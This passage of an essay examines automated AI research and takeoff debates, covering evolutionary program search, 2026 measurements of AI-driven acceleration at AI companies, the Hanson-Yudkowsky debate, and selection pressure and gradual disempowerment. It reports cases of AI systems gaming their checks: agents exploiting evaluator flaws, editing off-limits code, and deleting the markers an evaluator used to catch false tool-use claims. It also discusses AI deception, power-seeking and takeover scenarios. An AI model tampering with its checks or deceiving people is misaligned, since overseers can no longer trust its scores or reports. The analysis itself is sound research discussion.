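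Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and used a standard tuning method to adjust the numbers in them, with 24 tests per program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, tuning did at least as well as all the remaining rounds of evolution. Reasoning also helped less with the last improvements in Saral and colleagues' wheel experiments.

These comparisons are less conclusive than they look. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that improve recommendations and search rankings, none of which had been compared with a random search on the same budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues found that the ranking of methods can depend on the budget. On one task, the method that ranked worst with a single starting program ranked best with 40. There is good evidence that intelligence and selection work better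 together than either does alone, but it doesn't show how many trials intelligence saves in general.

### Training as a search

The language models inside these systems also come from a search. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Developers start with random weights and have the model guess the next word in a piece of text. A computer measures how wrong the guess is and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After repeating this over trillions of words, the model can write essays and programs, but its developers can explain only a little of how it does so.

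This is competence without comprehension, in Dennett's phrase, though the search is far from blind. A computer would need about a billion tests to find out by trial and error which way to adjust each of a billion weights. *Backpropagation*, a method based on calculus, finds all the adjustments with roughly three times the computation of one test. This works because people designed the network so that they could trace how each weight affects the error. They also choose the training text and what counts as an error.

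Training a language model supports the objection's account of where designs come from, because nobody had to understand language well enough to write the model's rules by hand. But it is poor evidence against an intelligence explosion, because a machine can use the same kind of search to produce more intelligence. TJ's proposal to let computers search for good designs may also not be an alternative to building AI, because people who follow it may end up building AI.

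Choices about the training setup, such as the kind of network or the mixture of text, are harder to improve in this way. Researchers can't use calculus to find out which option is better, so they have to train a model and test it, which can take months at full size. Good judgment about what to try matters most for these choices, and AI researchers would have to supply it.

### Good evaluators are hard to build

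In the 1950s the mathematician Paul Erdős posed a problem about dividing the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups. Subtracting each number in one group from each number in the other gives a list of differences, and Erdős asked how few times the most common difference could appear. For very large n, mathematicians had shown that this count need not exceed 0.380926 times n. AlphaEvolve lowered the figure to 0.380924. The improvement is tiny, but a computer can check it exactly, so nobody has to trust the language model that helped find it.

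Few problems have such a good evaluator. Cruz-Benito and colleagues' search at first settled on a family of codes that could store a lot of information but gave almost no protection against errors. The usual program for estimating protection failed to detect this. Even after 1.5 million attempts on one code, it gave an upper limit of 14 when the true value was 2. A slower, exact method found the right answer in under a second for codes of this kind, so the researchers added it to their checks.

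Selection favors a program that exploits a flaw in the evaluator as readily as one that contains a good idea. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two programs that exploited the same flaw. In a longer run, the search also modified code that was meant to be off limits. When Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the evaluator used to detect false claims.

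People therefore have to put much of their own understanding into the evaluator. Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design *probes*, small programs that monitor what happens inside a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tested about 2,500 designs and could greatly improve on a simple one. But setting up a good test took a lot of work, and the researchers recommend the method for problems that people can reduce to one or a few numbers.

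Letting a language model judge its own work is not yet a good substitute for outside feedback. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems in which models criticise and revise their own answers. Most stop improving after a few rounds, and some get worse without outside feedback. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a recent attempt to get around this problem, evolves the evaluators along with the agents.

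#### Automated laboratories

Novikov and colleagues excluded problems that need manual experiments. Robots can do some of these experiments, but they can't make chemicals react as fast as a computer runs code. In 2020, Benjamin Burger and colleagues in Liverpool reported that a mobile robot ran 688 experiments in eight days to find better mixtures for producing hydrogen from water using light. A search program that had no chemical knowledge built in chose each batch based on earlier results, and the best mixture was six times as active as the initial ones.

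Selection succeeded here with very little intelligence, but at only 86 experiments a day. At that rate, 5,000 trials, a plausible number for AlphaEvolve, would take about two months, and FunSearch's two million would take 64 years. More robots would help where experiments can run in parallel. A better model is worth more when trials run in a laboratory than when they run on a computer, because each trial it avoids would have taken much longer.

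Automated laboratories can also misjudge their results. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, after trying 355 recipes. The next year, chemists who checked the results concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. They thought the software had misread many of the X-ray measurements used to identify the products. Running more experiments doesn't fix this kind of mistake, and a system that learns from its results may repeat it.

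### The Goodhart Singularity

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) uses it to argue that automating AI research wouldn't quickly produce a machine that is superhuman at everything. He expects AI systems isolated in a data centre to keep improving at benchmarks, while their developers mistake this for progress towards general superintelligence.

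Reed thinks AI systems become good at what they can practise. They can practise programming because the internet is full of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write well about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't a very good player. Reed concludes that AI companies will have to put their systems to work in the economy to give them the practice they need, which takes time and money.

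Reed considers three replies. The first is that better AI could learn from much less data. He answers that for many tasks the relevant data doesn't exist, and even a very efficient learner can't learn from nothing. This is a good answer if the task depends on local facts nobody has recorded, but it is weaker if a system can work out most of what it needs from general knowledge, as a new employee often does.

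The second reply is that AI systems could practise in simulations, but somebody has to know whether the simulations are accurate. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. He also relies on Hayek's argument about markets. No simulation can reveal in advance which product customers will prefer, though a good one can rule out many bad products.

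The third reply is that AI systems don't have to know everything before they leave the data centre if they can learn very quickly afterwards. Reed doubts that they could develop this ability without a wide range of real problems to test it on. I. J. Good's argument holds up best against this objection, because a data centre contains a wide range of problems, including games, mathematics, programming and simulated worlds. Human beings evolved their ability to learn without practising calculus or flying aircraft, yet they can learn both. Reed doesn't claim to have settled whether a machine's ability to learn would carry over as well, and the question remains open.

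Improvements in evolved programs only sometimes carry over to new tests or language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although it had not been evolved on that test. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer language model into it, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent with the same model. But with either of two other models, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only about one percentage point higher than the starting agent. Pelleriti and colleagues retested programs for programming-contest problems on hidden cases and found that, for two of the four systems, the programs were too specialised to the visible cases on at least 30% of the problems.

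All of these tests involve only programming, where Reed expects AI to do well. Google's rule for assigning jobs went further, since the system developed it in a simulator and it produced gains in real data centres. But Google had accurate records of the jobs and machines to simulate, and a company that wants an AI system to negotiate contracts has no comparable records.

Reed's argument is therefore stronger against a sudden jump to superhuman ability in every field than against rapid progress in AI research. He accepts that AI may automate that research and expects superintelligence to arrive eventually through wide use. A system superhuman only at programming and AI research could still do a great deal, including designing better ways to collect the data it lacked. How quickly it could do this would depend partly on how much access people gave it to the world outside the data centre.

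## What automated AI research has achieved so far

By mid-2026, Claude was writing most of the new code at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents were working more hours than its researchers. For this to lead to an intelligence explosion, the extra work has to make AI improve faster, and the better AI has to speed up research again. There is now some evidence that AI is improving faster, but very little on whether those improvements are speeding up research in turn.

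### What the companies measure

Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which chose what to measure and did the measuring themselves. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports Anthropic's figures on code. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) adds an index of how much of Anthropic's research Claude performs. OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, also in September 2026.

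| Company and period | Result | What the company counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Claude wrote over 80% of new code | lines added to the main codebase that Anthropic could trace to Claude |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | 8 times as much code per engineer as in 2024 | lines the typical engineer added per day |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 4 times as much output per researcher | the median guess of 130 research staff, compared with having no AI |
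| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development | work in which Claude does most of a task while a person supervises |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 days of agent work per day of human work | the agents' running time, in eight-hour days |

Claude's share of the code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent. Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. It also expects the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold gain its researchers guessed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR's own research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

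The word "leads" comes from a six-level scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level, the fourth above zero, the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction. Claude's share of work at this level was below 1% in February. At the top level, an AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without anyone's help. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude did that. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other work records. A high score on the index doesn't show that people have become unimportant. If a researcher takes ten minutes to choose an experiment and Claude takes two days to run it, Claude has done nearly all of the work, but the researcher's choice may determine whether the experiment was worth running.

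OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Among the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, over half still needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

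In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmark scores may not reflect how much automation happens in practice. One measure they propose is the share of research spending that goes to capital, which should rise if companies are replacing researchers with machines. This measure doesn't rely on people's judgments of their own productivity.

### Running experiments and choosing them

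Anthropic gives every new model the same programming test, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Like the problems that suit evolutionary search, the test has a fixed goal and a quick, reliable score. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how slow the starting code was, so real training runs wouldn't speed up by as much.

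A more open-ended project tested whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how well the weak model did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers, then tried to close the gap without using those answers. Two people closed 23% of it in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which is a problem for plans to save computing power by experimenting only on small models.

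Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment about what to try next. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If these rates held generally, Mythos Preview's suggestions would be preferred more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's choices were wrong turns.

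Tests by outsiders have had less favourable results. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported on agents that attempted open-ended AI research. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected the results. Their standards are harder to score than a program's speed. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports a November test of six models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on its index of benchmarks.

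In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a simpler test in which he, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did so after a single instruction, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several, apparently with some success. The new model was still not very good, which didn't surprise him given his limited computing power. He thinks such tests mostly show that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, and that it is still unclear whether AI could build a much better successor on its own.

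### How much faster AI is improving

The best evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

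METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This was more than many people expected. In the spring, Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Anthropic's estimate six weeks earlier had been at least 1.5 times. Some of the change came from better data, because METR could include unreleased Anthropic models. Someone looking only at the public models could still argue that the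 pace hadn't changed apart from one jump, with Mythos Preview in April.

The estimate also depends on when the faster trend began. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two calculations Anthropic made from the data available in the spring.

| Assumed start of the faster trend | Points per year before | Points per year after | Acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
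| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the larger figure mostly reflects a single jump. METR's longer series is much better evidence of a lasting change, though a year is still a short time.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain. If the speed of progress exactly doubled and the effects of the different causes are additive, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast.

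Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code at the time, so better training methods can nearly double the pace even when people do most of the research. Such methods could also explain at least part of the acceleration in 2026.

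METR had evidence that might rule this out, but readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of it. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but he thought that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

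### Why so much more work brings less progress

Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code, but its models were improving only about twice as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as usual. These estimates would imply an even wider gap, but METR considered them very weak evidence. Even so, the figures fit the view that writing code was only one of several constraints on AI research.

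Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much faster research had become, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. He began with the case where every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. In that case, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, even instantaneous coding would only double the amount of code they produced. An eightfold rise would be possible only if coding had originally taken at least seven-eighths of their time.

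That seems unlikely, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. AI may have sped up the other work too. Each project may now use more code, because the code saves effort elsewhere or because nobody bothers to keep it short. Researchers may also be doing extra projects that are worth less than the ones they would have done anyway. For example, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic thinks that nobody would otherwise have done the work. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of an engineer's normal work would exaggerate their value.

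Anthropic's own account also fits a bottleneck in selection, in which AI makes it much easier to produce variants but people still have to decide which ones to keep. As engineers produced more code, reviewers couldn't keep up. Staff also came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue. A participant in the discussion of Kwa's post described something similar in product development, where a team could test more ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

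AI can also do some of this selection. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. Review is therefore less of a limit than if only people could do it, although the reviewer would still have missed most of those bugs.

Computing power is another likely bottleneck. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but they also had many more chips than a year earlier. That month, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, Astra's share of the chips in one type of training work fell by 59.2%, while use by other models rose enough to replace about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if chips were scarce, though those experiments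 may have been less valuable.

#### Programs that nobody downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied software development more widely and found that AI greatly increased coding activity, but that releases of finished software rose much less and downloads didn't rise to match. TJ could fairly cite this in support of the objection, since somebody still had to finish the programs, and users still had to find and choose them.

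There are other possible explanations. People may write many of the programs only for their own use. Downloads may rise once users hear about the new programs. Much of the extra code may come from beginners or be of poor quality. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of progress, because users have only so much time. If a better calendar app replaces a worse one on a million phones, people are better off, but the number of calendar apps in use doesn't change.

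The result is also less relevant to an intelligence explosion than to the wider economy. A new calendar app achieves little until many people choose it, whereas a new AI model can start helping with research as soon as its developers find it useful. Slow adoption by customers could reduce the money available for chips, but it wouldn't stop AI from speeding up work inside the company that built it. Slow review of research results would affect that work much more directly.

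#### How much help it takes to double progress

Researchers disagreed about how much more productive individuals would have to become for overall AI progress to double. Anthropic estimated that the gain would have to be about ten times the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean that people would have to be about 40 times as productive, which it considered far too high. It guessed that working about five times as fast would be enough, and thought that another group's model implied about eight times.

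METR's findings support the lower estimates of the gain needed for a doubling. If AI has caused most of a doubling, that gain must be far below 40 times, since even the enthusiastic replies to the internal polls averaged only 12 times. Bottlenecks would then be real but less severe than Anthropic had supposed. This inference depends on METR's estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

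A doubling of the pace doesn't show whether r is above 1, the condition for progress to keep accelerating. A workshop that replaces its hand tools with power tools may double its yearly output without one year's output making the next year's any larger. Anthropic's adoption of coding agents could likewise have produced a one-time increase. Evidence of an explosion would be a pace that kept rising as the models improved, by more than extra staff and chips could explain.

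METR found no sign that a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in the conclusion. It also thought its estimate of the acceleration might be too low for the future if AI took over more research tasks.

Three of the unreleased models that METR examined finished training between July and October 2026. Companies can train several models at once, so the dates don't show that each model helped to build the next. If each did, gains could build up quickly, because a generation would take only a month or two.

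Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly through people working with AI's help, not through fully autonomous AI work, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of these results, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 of the interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five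 mentioned data.

Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the important ones. Another researcher thought self-improvement would become possible once models could judge their own answers, because progress would no longer have to wait for people.

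Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen predictions of failure turn out wrong. Sceptics replied that companies have to impress investors. Some academics admitted that a colleague who talked about an intelligence explosion might look like a crackpot.

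The sample can't show how common these opinions are, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of them through personal contacts and recommendations. They also used Claude to help classify the answers. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected AI companies to reserve models that could speed up AI research for internal use. A year later, METR had to rely on unreleased models to measure the acceleration at Anthropic.

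One company researcher objected to the idea that self-improvement isn't happening today and that somebody will suddenly get it to work. He expected it to arrive much more gradually.

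## What remains of the takeoff concerns if the objection is right

If TJ is right that people make most progress by trying many things and keeping what works, a company trying to build much better AI would have to wait for test results, borrow ideas from others, and learn from customers what its systems were good for. Its progress would probably be gradual. It would struggle to get far ahead because its rivals would be learning from their own trials, and outsiders could follow much of what was happening from the products on sale.

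### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson gave the best version of this argument in a debate with Yudkowsky that began in 2008 on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, and continued in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Hanson objected to a *local* explosion, which they called "foom". In his description, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), a small team with tiny resources on a global scale finds a big innovation in AI software design and applies it to its own system. The improved system helps the team find more innovations, faster than everyone else combined, until it is more powerful than the rest of the world. According to Sotala's summary of the debate (2013), Hanson put the chance of such a sudden rise below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

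In *What Core Argument?* (2008), Hanson estimated that the AI's capability would have to double about sixty times in a week, or about once every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that he expected an AI to need some years to reach the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if the explosion then took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the world noticed after one year, people might have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

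Hanson relied partly on research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Innovations with wide uses are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Since intelligence covers nearly every mental task, he expected AI to improve in the same piecemeal way. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he added an argument from history. Growth has sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and the gains spread more widely each time. Chimpanzees got nothing from human culture because they couldn't copy it, but latecomers to farming and industry still gained a great deal. Hanson himself called these three events a weak guide.

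Hanson and Yudkowsky also pictured intelligence differently. Hanson compared it to the quality of a city. New York is a good city because of thousands of little things, and if intelligence is like that, a team would have to get ahead in thousands of ways at once to leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a car, a machine with a particular function that one team can get working first. If he is right, a team needs only one working design to get that far ahead.

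Hanson was certain that someone with a roomful of technology from a thousand years in the future could take over the world, but he doubted that one group could get that far ahead alone. He never claimed that progress had to be slow. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected a transition lasting about a decade, some time in the next few centuries, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. This is gradual compared with a takeoff that lasts a week, but an economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year.

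Hanson also allowed one exception. If engineers learned to copy a human brain into a computer, an almost correct copy might not work at all, while a correct one would work as well as a person. If computing was cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run many copies at once. Hanson thought computing would probably still be expensive. But the example weakens the inference from gradual research to gradual results, because many small steps can produce a sudden change if they are worth little until the last one is in place.

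Yudkowsky's main answer was that an AI could improve its own mind in ways that people couldn't. A researcher who discovers a better way for a mind to work can publish it, but nobody can install it in a human brain. An AI could install it in itself and then look for the next one. He therefore expected the first AI that really worked to surpass people, much as humans surpassed chimpanzees.

This explains why people would fall behind, but not why other AI systems would. Hanson noted that every competing team would have computer chips and editable code. If their systems could install one another's discoveries, ideas might spread even faster among machines than among people. Yudkowsky therefore also had to assume that the leading team would keep its discoveries to itself. He said in 2011 that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish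 theirs. Hanson replied that secrets leak when employees change jobs, and that companies move to places like Silicon Valley despite knowing this because they gain from other companies' leaks.

Anthropic recently kept the causes of its speed-up secret to avoid helping other companies. This suggests that rivals could use the discoveries, as Hanson would expect, and that companies have a reason to hide them, as Yudkowsky would expect.

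*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* grades the incidental predictions each man made during the debate and puts Hanson slightly ahead. Hanson expected capable AI to come mainly from huge amounts of knowledge and computing power, and language models do get much of their ability from both. However, one general design, the transformer, now handles a very wide range of tasks, which is more like Yudkowsky's car than Hanson's city. Neither fact settles what will happen once AI systems do most of the research. The audience at Jane Street favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, and many more people were undecided.

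#### How many leaders, and who can see them

The objection gives some reason to expect only a few companies to lead AI development, because progress would require many trials, and few companies can afford trials of the largest models. Yudkowsky's scenario of a small team in a basement taking the lead would then be unlikely, but one very large company could still do so.

A lead matters more when AI is improving faster. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. If AI systems become twice as efficient every year, a three-month lead makes the leader's systems about 19% more efficient than the rival's. If they become twice as efficient every month, the same lead makes the leader's systems eight times as efficient.

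Gradual progress may not be visible to the public either, because a company can keep its best model for internal research instead of selling it. METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, for example, came partly from unreleased models.

### Where the objection fails as a reply

TJ's claim is about innovation as a whole, so it could be true even if one field advanced very quickly. If 1% of an economy grows tenfold in a year and the rest stands still, the total grows by only 9%. AI research may be such a field, because researchers run most of their trials on computers, while drug companies have to wait for patients and carmakers for factories. A shortage of computing power could still hold AI researchers back. That is a good argument against a sudden takeoff, but it doesn't depend on TJ's claim, and would be just as strong if intelligence were the main driver of innovation everywhere else.

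TJ also counts human intelligence among the designs that natural selection produced. This undermines a common argument that advanced AI must be far off because nobody understands intelligence well enough to build it. Natural selection involves no understanding, yet it produced human minds, which shows that a theory of intelligence isn't necessary. Developers already train language models with a search of this general kind, though calculus makes theirs far more efficient. Evolution needed billions of years, however, so we can't infer from it how long the search for advanced AI will take.

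Building a mind without a theory also makes it harder to control. Yudkowsky thought the most likely outcome by default was an AI built by researchers with only shallow insights, which improves itself haphazardly while its values may drift. Human beings are a partial precedent. Natural selection favoured people who left more surviving offspring, yet birth rates have fallen sharply in many countries, as the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine*. A process that selects for one result can therefore produce a mind that later pursues another. Developers who select AI systems by their results could have the same problem.

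The objection also relies too heavily on the past. In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have watched life evolve and now see the first humans with language. The Believer expects brains to start designing complicated machines within centuries, far faster than evolution could. The Skeptic replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing this, and that no hand axe compares with a dividing cell. The Skeptic also can't see how brains would make anything without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins.

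The Skeptic is right about the past, since intelligence had until then contributed almost nothing to the world's designs. But it would have been a bad mistake to conclude that more intelligence would add little. TJ likewise infers the effect of adding more intelligence from its share of past innovation.

The parable doesn't show that such inferences usually fail, because Yudkowsky chose a case in which he knew the sceptic would be wrong. A commenter observed that the parable makes radical change look possible but not probable. Someone else could write a similar story about a sceptic who correctly doubted that everyone would soon own a flying car. To judge which story is the better guide, we need evidence about what happens when researchers get more intelligence to work with, and cases in which inventors managed without it can't provide that.

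### Competition among AI systems

At the end of the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that even if many AI systems shared in the progress, people would still be left behind, because nobody can upgrade a biological brain. A gradual takeoff with many actors could therefore end badly too.

*Intelligence or Evolution?* distinguishes two ways to explain how the future turns out. Either someone wanted that outcome, or selective forces, including those of markets, favoured it without anyone aiming for it. People who fear a sudden takeoff are mostly thinking of the first kind of explanation, in which a powerful AI gets what it wants. TJ's account of innovation gives more weight to the second.

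Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems because there will be many of them, some will do better than others, and developers will copy features of the successful ones. He thinks competition will push companies and governments to give the most effective systems more and more control, and he expects those systems to "be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

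Suppose two supermarkets use AI systems to negotiate with farmers. One system always tells the truth, while the other leaves out awkward facts and gets lower prices. The second system's owner can then undercut the first supermarket, which has to buy a similar system or lose customers. Neither supermarket asked for a dishonest negotiator, but the dishonest system was better at getting the low prices they asked for.

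#### Wild animals or farm animals

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and they often don't breed dogs that bite people. Boudry and Friederich think the important question is who controls reproduction. People decided to build GPT-5; it didn't arise from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. People can also be expected to reject systems that show signs of deceit. Domestication is therefore a better comparison than evolution in the wild.

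They also deny that competition always makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators require it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics expected competition to erode its safety standards.

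Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI would be safe. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. AI may also be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses and its developers understand so little of how it works. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

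How much domestication helps depends on what the breeders, in this case the customers, want. A plane crash harms both the passengers and the airline, so customers reward safe airlines. But the supermarket gains from its negotiator's dishonesty at the farmers' expense, and shoppers looking for low prices will reward that dishonesty unless the law prevents it.

What developers select for also depends on what they can see. For example, one of Zhang and colleagues' coding agents got a perfect score by tampering with the test for false claims. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI which hides its selfishness from the people selecting it must already be selfish, so selection for deceit can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would also require selfishness to build up over many generations without the developers noticing. But the coding agent could fool the evaluator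 without being selfish, since it only had to score well on a faulty test. Boudry and Friederich could call this something other than natural selection, though they admit that the distinction would be little consolation after a catastrophe.

Their reply also relies on foresight. They expect blind selection to matter less as people, and perhaps later AI systems, take charge of what gets made. Foresight plays a much smaller role in TJ's account of markets, where companies try things and customers decide the outcome. So using the objection to dismiss a sudden takeoff also weakens one of the best replies to Hendrycks.

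The two positions can be partly reconciled, because rejecting a bad design often takes less foresight than inventing a good one, just as a diner can send back a bad soup without knowing how to cook. But this works only if whoever judges the design can detect what is wrong with it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system is selfish. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of the three can run without people. A company needs staff, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a newspaper needs writers and readers. As AI systems take over these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to do what people want.

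Each decision to hand work over to AI can make sense to the person who makes it. Suppose a bank's staff take three days to approve a loan, while a rival's AI takes a minute. The bank's managers may want to keep people in charge, but they will lose customers if they keep them there. If the companies that hand over such decisions begin with a tenth of the market and grow 10% a year faster than the others, they will have half of it after about 23 years and nine-tenths after 46. It will happen sooner if other companies copy them. None of this requires AI to improve during those years.

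Kulveit and co-authors expect changes in one area to reinforce changes in others. Companies that grow rich through AI can pay for more lobbying, and AI systems that write much of the news can affect how people vote. A government funded mainly by taxes on automated companies would depend less on its citizens' work, as some governments funded by oil revenue already do. Eventually people might be unable to regain their influence, even though nobody had set out to take it.

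One reply is that people would still own the companies and could use their own AI systems to spot the danger and demand better laws. This is a serious reply if those systems are reliable. But even with reliable advice, the bank's owner would lose customers if she kept her slower staff. She needs an agreement that binds her rivals too, which is hard to get when some are in other countries.

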